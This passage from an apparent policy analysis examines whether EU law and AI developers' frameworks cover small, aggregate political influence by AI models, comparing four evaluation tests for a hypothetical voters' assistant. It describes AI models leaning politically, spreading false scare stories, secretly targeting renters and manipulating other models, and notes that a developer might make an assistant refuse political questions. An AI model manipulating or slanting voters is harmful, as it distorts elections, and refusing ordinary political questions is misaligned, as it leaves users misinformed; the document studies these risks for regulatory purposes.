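Intent matters even more in Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses. The list includes systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or how people vote. Developers of such systems will have to manage risks, test for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A model that a party commissions to win votes would count as high-risk, but a model that favors the party because of its training data would not, even if it won the party more votes.

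The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closest to covering aggregate harm. Under Article 34, very large platforms and search engines must assess any foreseeable negative effects of their services on "civic discourse and electoral processes", whether or not the influence is deliberate, false or illegal. But the article applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the voters' assistant is too small. Twenty rival assistants with a million users each would also be exempt, even if they all leaned the same way. X's "Explain this post" feature isn't exempt, because it belongs to a platform that the law already covers.

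| Rule | What it covers | Does it apply in December 2026? | Would it cover a slight, accidental lean in the voters' assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulation or deception likely to cause significant harm | Yes | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Society-wide risks from the most capable models | Yes | Unclear |
| AI Act, Annex III | Systems meant to influence votes | Not until December 2027 | No |
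| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Effects of very large services on public debate and elections | Yes | No, too few users |

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the AI Act's current timetable. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, though the Commission could not fine developers for neglecting those duties until August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises an amendment that postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and do not concern persuasion.

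A separate regulation on political advertising could apply if a party paid for the slant. Since October 2025, it has required campaigns that target people online to get those people's explicit consent and to use only personal data collected from them. If a party paid the assistant's developer to show its rent argument to users whom a model had identified as renters, that could break the rule, since many of those users never agreed to political targeting. The same argument in an ordinary, unpaid answer probably isn't advertising.

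### Whether cumulative harm falls between the laws

Kommerskollegium, the Swedish trade agency, argues that the main gap in these rules concerns lawful products. A design feature may have a minor effect on one person yet change what a population believes when millions of people encounter it every day. The agency finds that none of the EU laws it examines fully covers this kind of harm. Product safety law covers risks to mental health, but in practice only if they are concrete, immediate and traceable to the product. Consumer law protects people's purchasing decisions, not their political opinions. The Digital Services Act recognises the danger to elections but sets no threshold at which a regulator must act on the slow effect of lawful content.

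Market surveillance bodies supervise products and other regulators supervise platforms, but no authority has a mandate to deal with long-term effects on society. The agency compares this with the early regulation of chemicals, when laws dealt with one substance at a time. The EU later adopted a broader system, REACH, that considers combined exposure from many uses.

The agency wants regulators to treat recommendation systems and designs that maximise people's time online as central risks under the Digital Services Act, enforce the AI Act's bans consistently, and get better access to companies' data. It doesn't propose a new law.

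The agency's evidence of harm is weaker than its legal analysis. It cites the Facebook experiments on turnout and emotions as proof that algorithms change behaviour at scale, but those experiments measured influence rather than harm. The agency nonetheless concludes that the remaining question is whether such effects are large and lasting enough to regulate.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis and colleagues similarly argue that it is legal, though a problem, for AI systems that edit or explain posts to shift a user's stated opinion. Developers of general-purpose models must document their testing, but it is unclear whether they must test for political lean or tell anyone what they find. The duty to label AI-written text wouldn't help much either. It applies to text that informs the public about matters of public interest and lapses if a person reviews the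 text and takes editorial responsibility for it, so someone who posts an AI-edited opinion will rarely have to disclose the editing.

Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that biased edits count as a systemic risk under either law, because the edits are usually neither illegal nor false. They accept that bias might damage public debate or affect voting, but think judges would need evidence of a causal link. Showing an effect as small as 0.2 percentage points would take a very large experiment. They also say the AI Act is not yet in force, although the duties they discuss for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

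The best contrary reading is that EU law already recognises aggregate harm. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act explicitly covers elections and public debate, and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on society as a whole. Neither requires the content to be false. Kommerskollegium concedes in a footnote that the Digital Services Act's weakness is in enforcement, not in recognising such harm. A platform that had never checked its assistant for political lean could hardly claim to have assessed its effects on elections, even though the law gives no figure for an acceptable effect.

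This reading is convincing for very large platforms. It is less convincing for a medium-sized assistant, for several small ones that lean the same way, or for a slight bias in a model with no remarkable abilities. So there is a gap, but it is narrower than Kommerskollegium suggests.

Some harms would be hard to fit into any of these laws. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes a government consultation in which officials verify every commenter's identity. Officials have often treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cares about the subject. If everyone writes with AI, officials lose that sign and may misjudge what the public wants. Yet no letter is fraudulent, and the AI may not have changed anyone's mind. The draft also finds that the main American risk framework and the Council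 of Europe's AI treaty, like the AI Act, focus largely on individual harms and specific uses.

### What developers look for

Developers' own rules mostly concern misuse. Google DeepMind has an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a level of ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need special attention. King describes it as covering models that someone could misuse to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors in direct human-AI interactions", possibly causing severe harm. Severe harm could include the total harm to a population. But because the level is limited to misuse in direct interactions, it leaves out models that lean one way by accident and assistants that edit what people say to one another.

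DeepMind would not count good advice as manipulation. King contrasts a model that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a harmful choice. Both may change the person's mind, but DeepMind regards the first as beneficial persuasion.

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the main dangers in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it tests for severe risks. When it removed the category, it said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including investigating covert influence campaigns and banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying. These measures depend on who is using a model and why, so they don't address a slant in the model's answers to ordinary users. Later in 2025, however, OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits it to assessing harmful manipulation.

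Anthropic also prohibits customers from using its models for election misinformation and influence campaigns. Its constitution for Claude goes further and gives the model's reach as a reason for care even when nobody is misusing it. In November 2025, the company published a test that compares a model's answers to matching requests from opposite political sides. Such a test could find the slant in the voters' assistant, which a search for manipulative tactics would probably miss, but it can't show whether the slant changes any votes.

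In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory report, Liu, Yu and colleagues name large-scale shifts in public attitudes as a danger, but they score models one conversation at a time. In their newest tests, ten models tried to persuade another language model instead of a person. When the task was to reverse the other model's attitude, the ten models moved that attitude in the intended direction in 82% to 99% of conversations. When the task was to change its vote, they succeeded in 65% to 94%.

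The attitude test counts any movement in the intended direction, however small, as a success, so a high score doesn't imply a large effect. The ranking also depended on the task, with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 the least successful of the ten models at reversing attitudes but the most successful at changing votes. Liu and colleagues think the scores are high partly because developers train models to please users, which makes the models easy to persuade. The results may therefore reflect how easily models are persuaded more than how people would respond.

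Their proposed remedy has the same limitation. They trained two models on 9,566 records of human behaviour, expanded with reasoning about how people resist persuasion. This reduced the average shift in opinion by 62% in the smaller model and 49% in the larger one. The training could protect AI agents that act on someone's behalf, but not a person talking with a persuasive model.

### Four tests applied to the voters' assistant

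These rules and policies draw on four ideas of what a test should detect. To compare them, suppose evaluators adopt the following invented standards.

- **Per-person test:** flags an assistant if it changes the decisions of the people it advises by at least 5 percentage points on average.
- **Process test:** flags an assistant that regularly uses manipulative tactics, whatever their effect.
- **Total test:** flags an assistant if the expected harm across all users is large. For elections, that means at least a 1% chance of changing the winner.
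- **Group test:** flags an assistant if it shifts the decisions of any group that evaluators chose in advance by at least 2 percentage points.

In each of the first four cases in the table, 40,000 votes switch. As in the earlier example, every margin up to 500,000 votes either way is equally likely, so the switched votes have an 8% chance of changing the winner. In the fifth case, the assistant gives 2 million smokers accurate advice about smoking, and 6% of them quit because of it.

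| Case | Per-person test | Process test | Total test | Group test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers with a slight lean | Passes | Passes | Flagged | Passes |
| False scare stories | Passes | Flagged | Flagged | Passes |
| An honest argument shown only to likely renters | Passes | Depends on whether secret targeting counts | Flagged | Flagged |
| A correct explanation of a tax plan | Passes | Passes | Flagged | Passes |
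| Accurate advice about smoking | Flagged | Passes | Passes | Flagged |

The per-person test does worst here. It passes everything that could swing the election and flags the health advice, because good advice on an important subject can have a large effect on the people who need it. The test is cheap to run, because a fairly small study can detect an effect of 5 points. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 points wouldn't solve the problem, because the test would then need a far larger study and would flag almost any useful advice.

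The process test handles the health advice and the tax plan correctly, and it requires only conversations and a definition of manipulation. But it can't detect a slant that appears only across thousands of truthful answers, unless evaluators also compare how the assistant treats each party. It would also flag the Commission's subliminal stop-smoking chatbot, which is a mistake only if manipulation is acceptable when it benefits the person. An AI judge will also misclassify some conversations, as the one in the DeepMind study did.

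Only the total test flags all four ways of switching 40,000 votes, including the harmless explanation of the tax plan. It passes the health advice because evaluators can agree that quitting smoking is good for people. They can't agree in the same way about which party should win, so the election standard counts any change of winner as harm. A total test that only counted changed decisions would also wrongly flag the health advice for getting 120,000 people to quit.

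This test also needs the most information. Evaluators must know the size of the effect, the number of users, how long the effect lasts, and how close the election is likely to be. The earlier estimates for the voters' assistant fall on both sides of the 1% limit, so it could pass easily or fail badly depending on untested assumptions.

The group test detects the effect on the targeted renters, whose support rose by 4 points. About 2,450 renters in each of two groups would be enough to detect it, but evaluators would have to think of testing renters beforehand and be able to identify them. The test misses the lean and the scare stories because they move every group by the same 0.2 points. Someone who considers the whole electorate the injured group would have to lower the threshold, and would then need about as much data as the total test requires. The test also flags the health advice, because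 smokers are a group too. A change in a group is a reason to ask what caused it, but it does not show that the group has lost anything.

### Popularity and lawful speech

The most serious objection to the total test is that it penalises popularity. Under the 1% standard, an assistant must switch fewer than 5,000 votes. An assistant with 20 million users would reach that limit with an average effect of 0.025 percentage points, while one with 100,000 users could have an average effect of almost 5 points and stay below it. A developer could therefore break the rule by gaining users, even if the assistant's answers stayed the same.

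The standard would also reward a fragmented market. If 20 developers each had a million users and an assistant with the same lean, each assistant would switch 2,000 votes and have a 0.4% chance of changing the winner. All of them would pass, although together they would have the same 8% chance as the original assistant. Regulators could avoid this by adding up the effects of all assistants with the same lean, but then a small developer might fail because of what its rivals did.

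One reply is that the law often imposes more duties on larger companies. Kommerskollegium points out that the Digital Services Act sets extra duties for services with more than 45 million users, and that competition authorities consider the combined effect of practices that would be trivial on their own. The same slant does more damage when more people encounter it, so the developer of a popular assistant has more reason to check for one. But the Act's extra duties mainly require companies to assess and reduce risks, undergo audits and give researchers access to data. They don't make lawful content illegal just because many people saw it.

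That difference also matters for free speech. If a developer could be fined whenever its assistant changed too many votes, its safest policy would be to make the assistant refuse political questions. Voters who had misunderstood a tax plan would stay misinformed. A widely read newspaper can also change votes, but few people would want a regulator to limit how persuasive its editorials may be.

Governments could also abuse such a power, since they would have the most reason to use it when voters were turning against them. Kommerskollegium's comparison of three legal systems illustrates the trade-off. Chinese authorities can act quickly against lawful content they consider harmful to society, but people there lack individual freedoms and due process. The United States protects speech strongly, so the options are mainly lawsuits over deceptive or addictive design. The EU has tried to avoid both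 extremes, and it has few tools against lawful influence.

These objections are strong against a ban or fine based on the total alone, but much weaker against a rule that a high estimated total leads to a closer examination. Evaluators could then check whether the assistant had misled people, treated the parties unevenly or targeted users secretly. They would clear the correct explanation of the tax plan but not the scare stories.

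The slight lean would still be hard to judge, because there is more than one defensible way to treat parties evenly, and each would make some assistants look biased. Regulators could leave that choice to developers and require them to publish their standard, test questions and results. Critics could then challenge the standard, and the government would not have to decide what an assistant may tell voters about the government itself.
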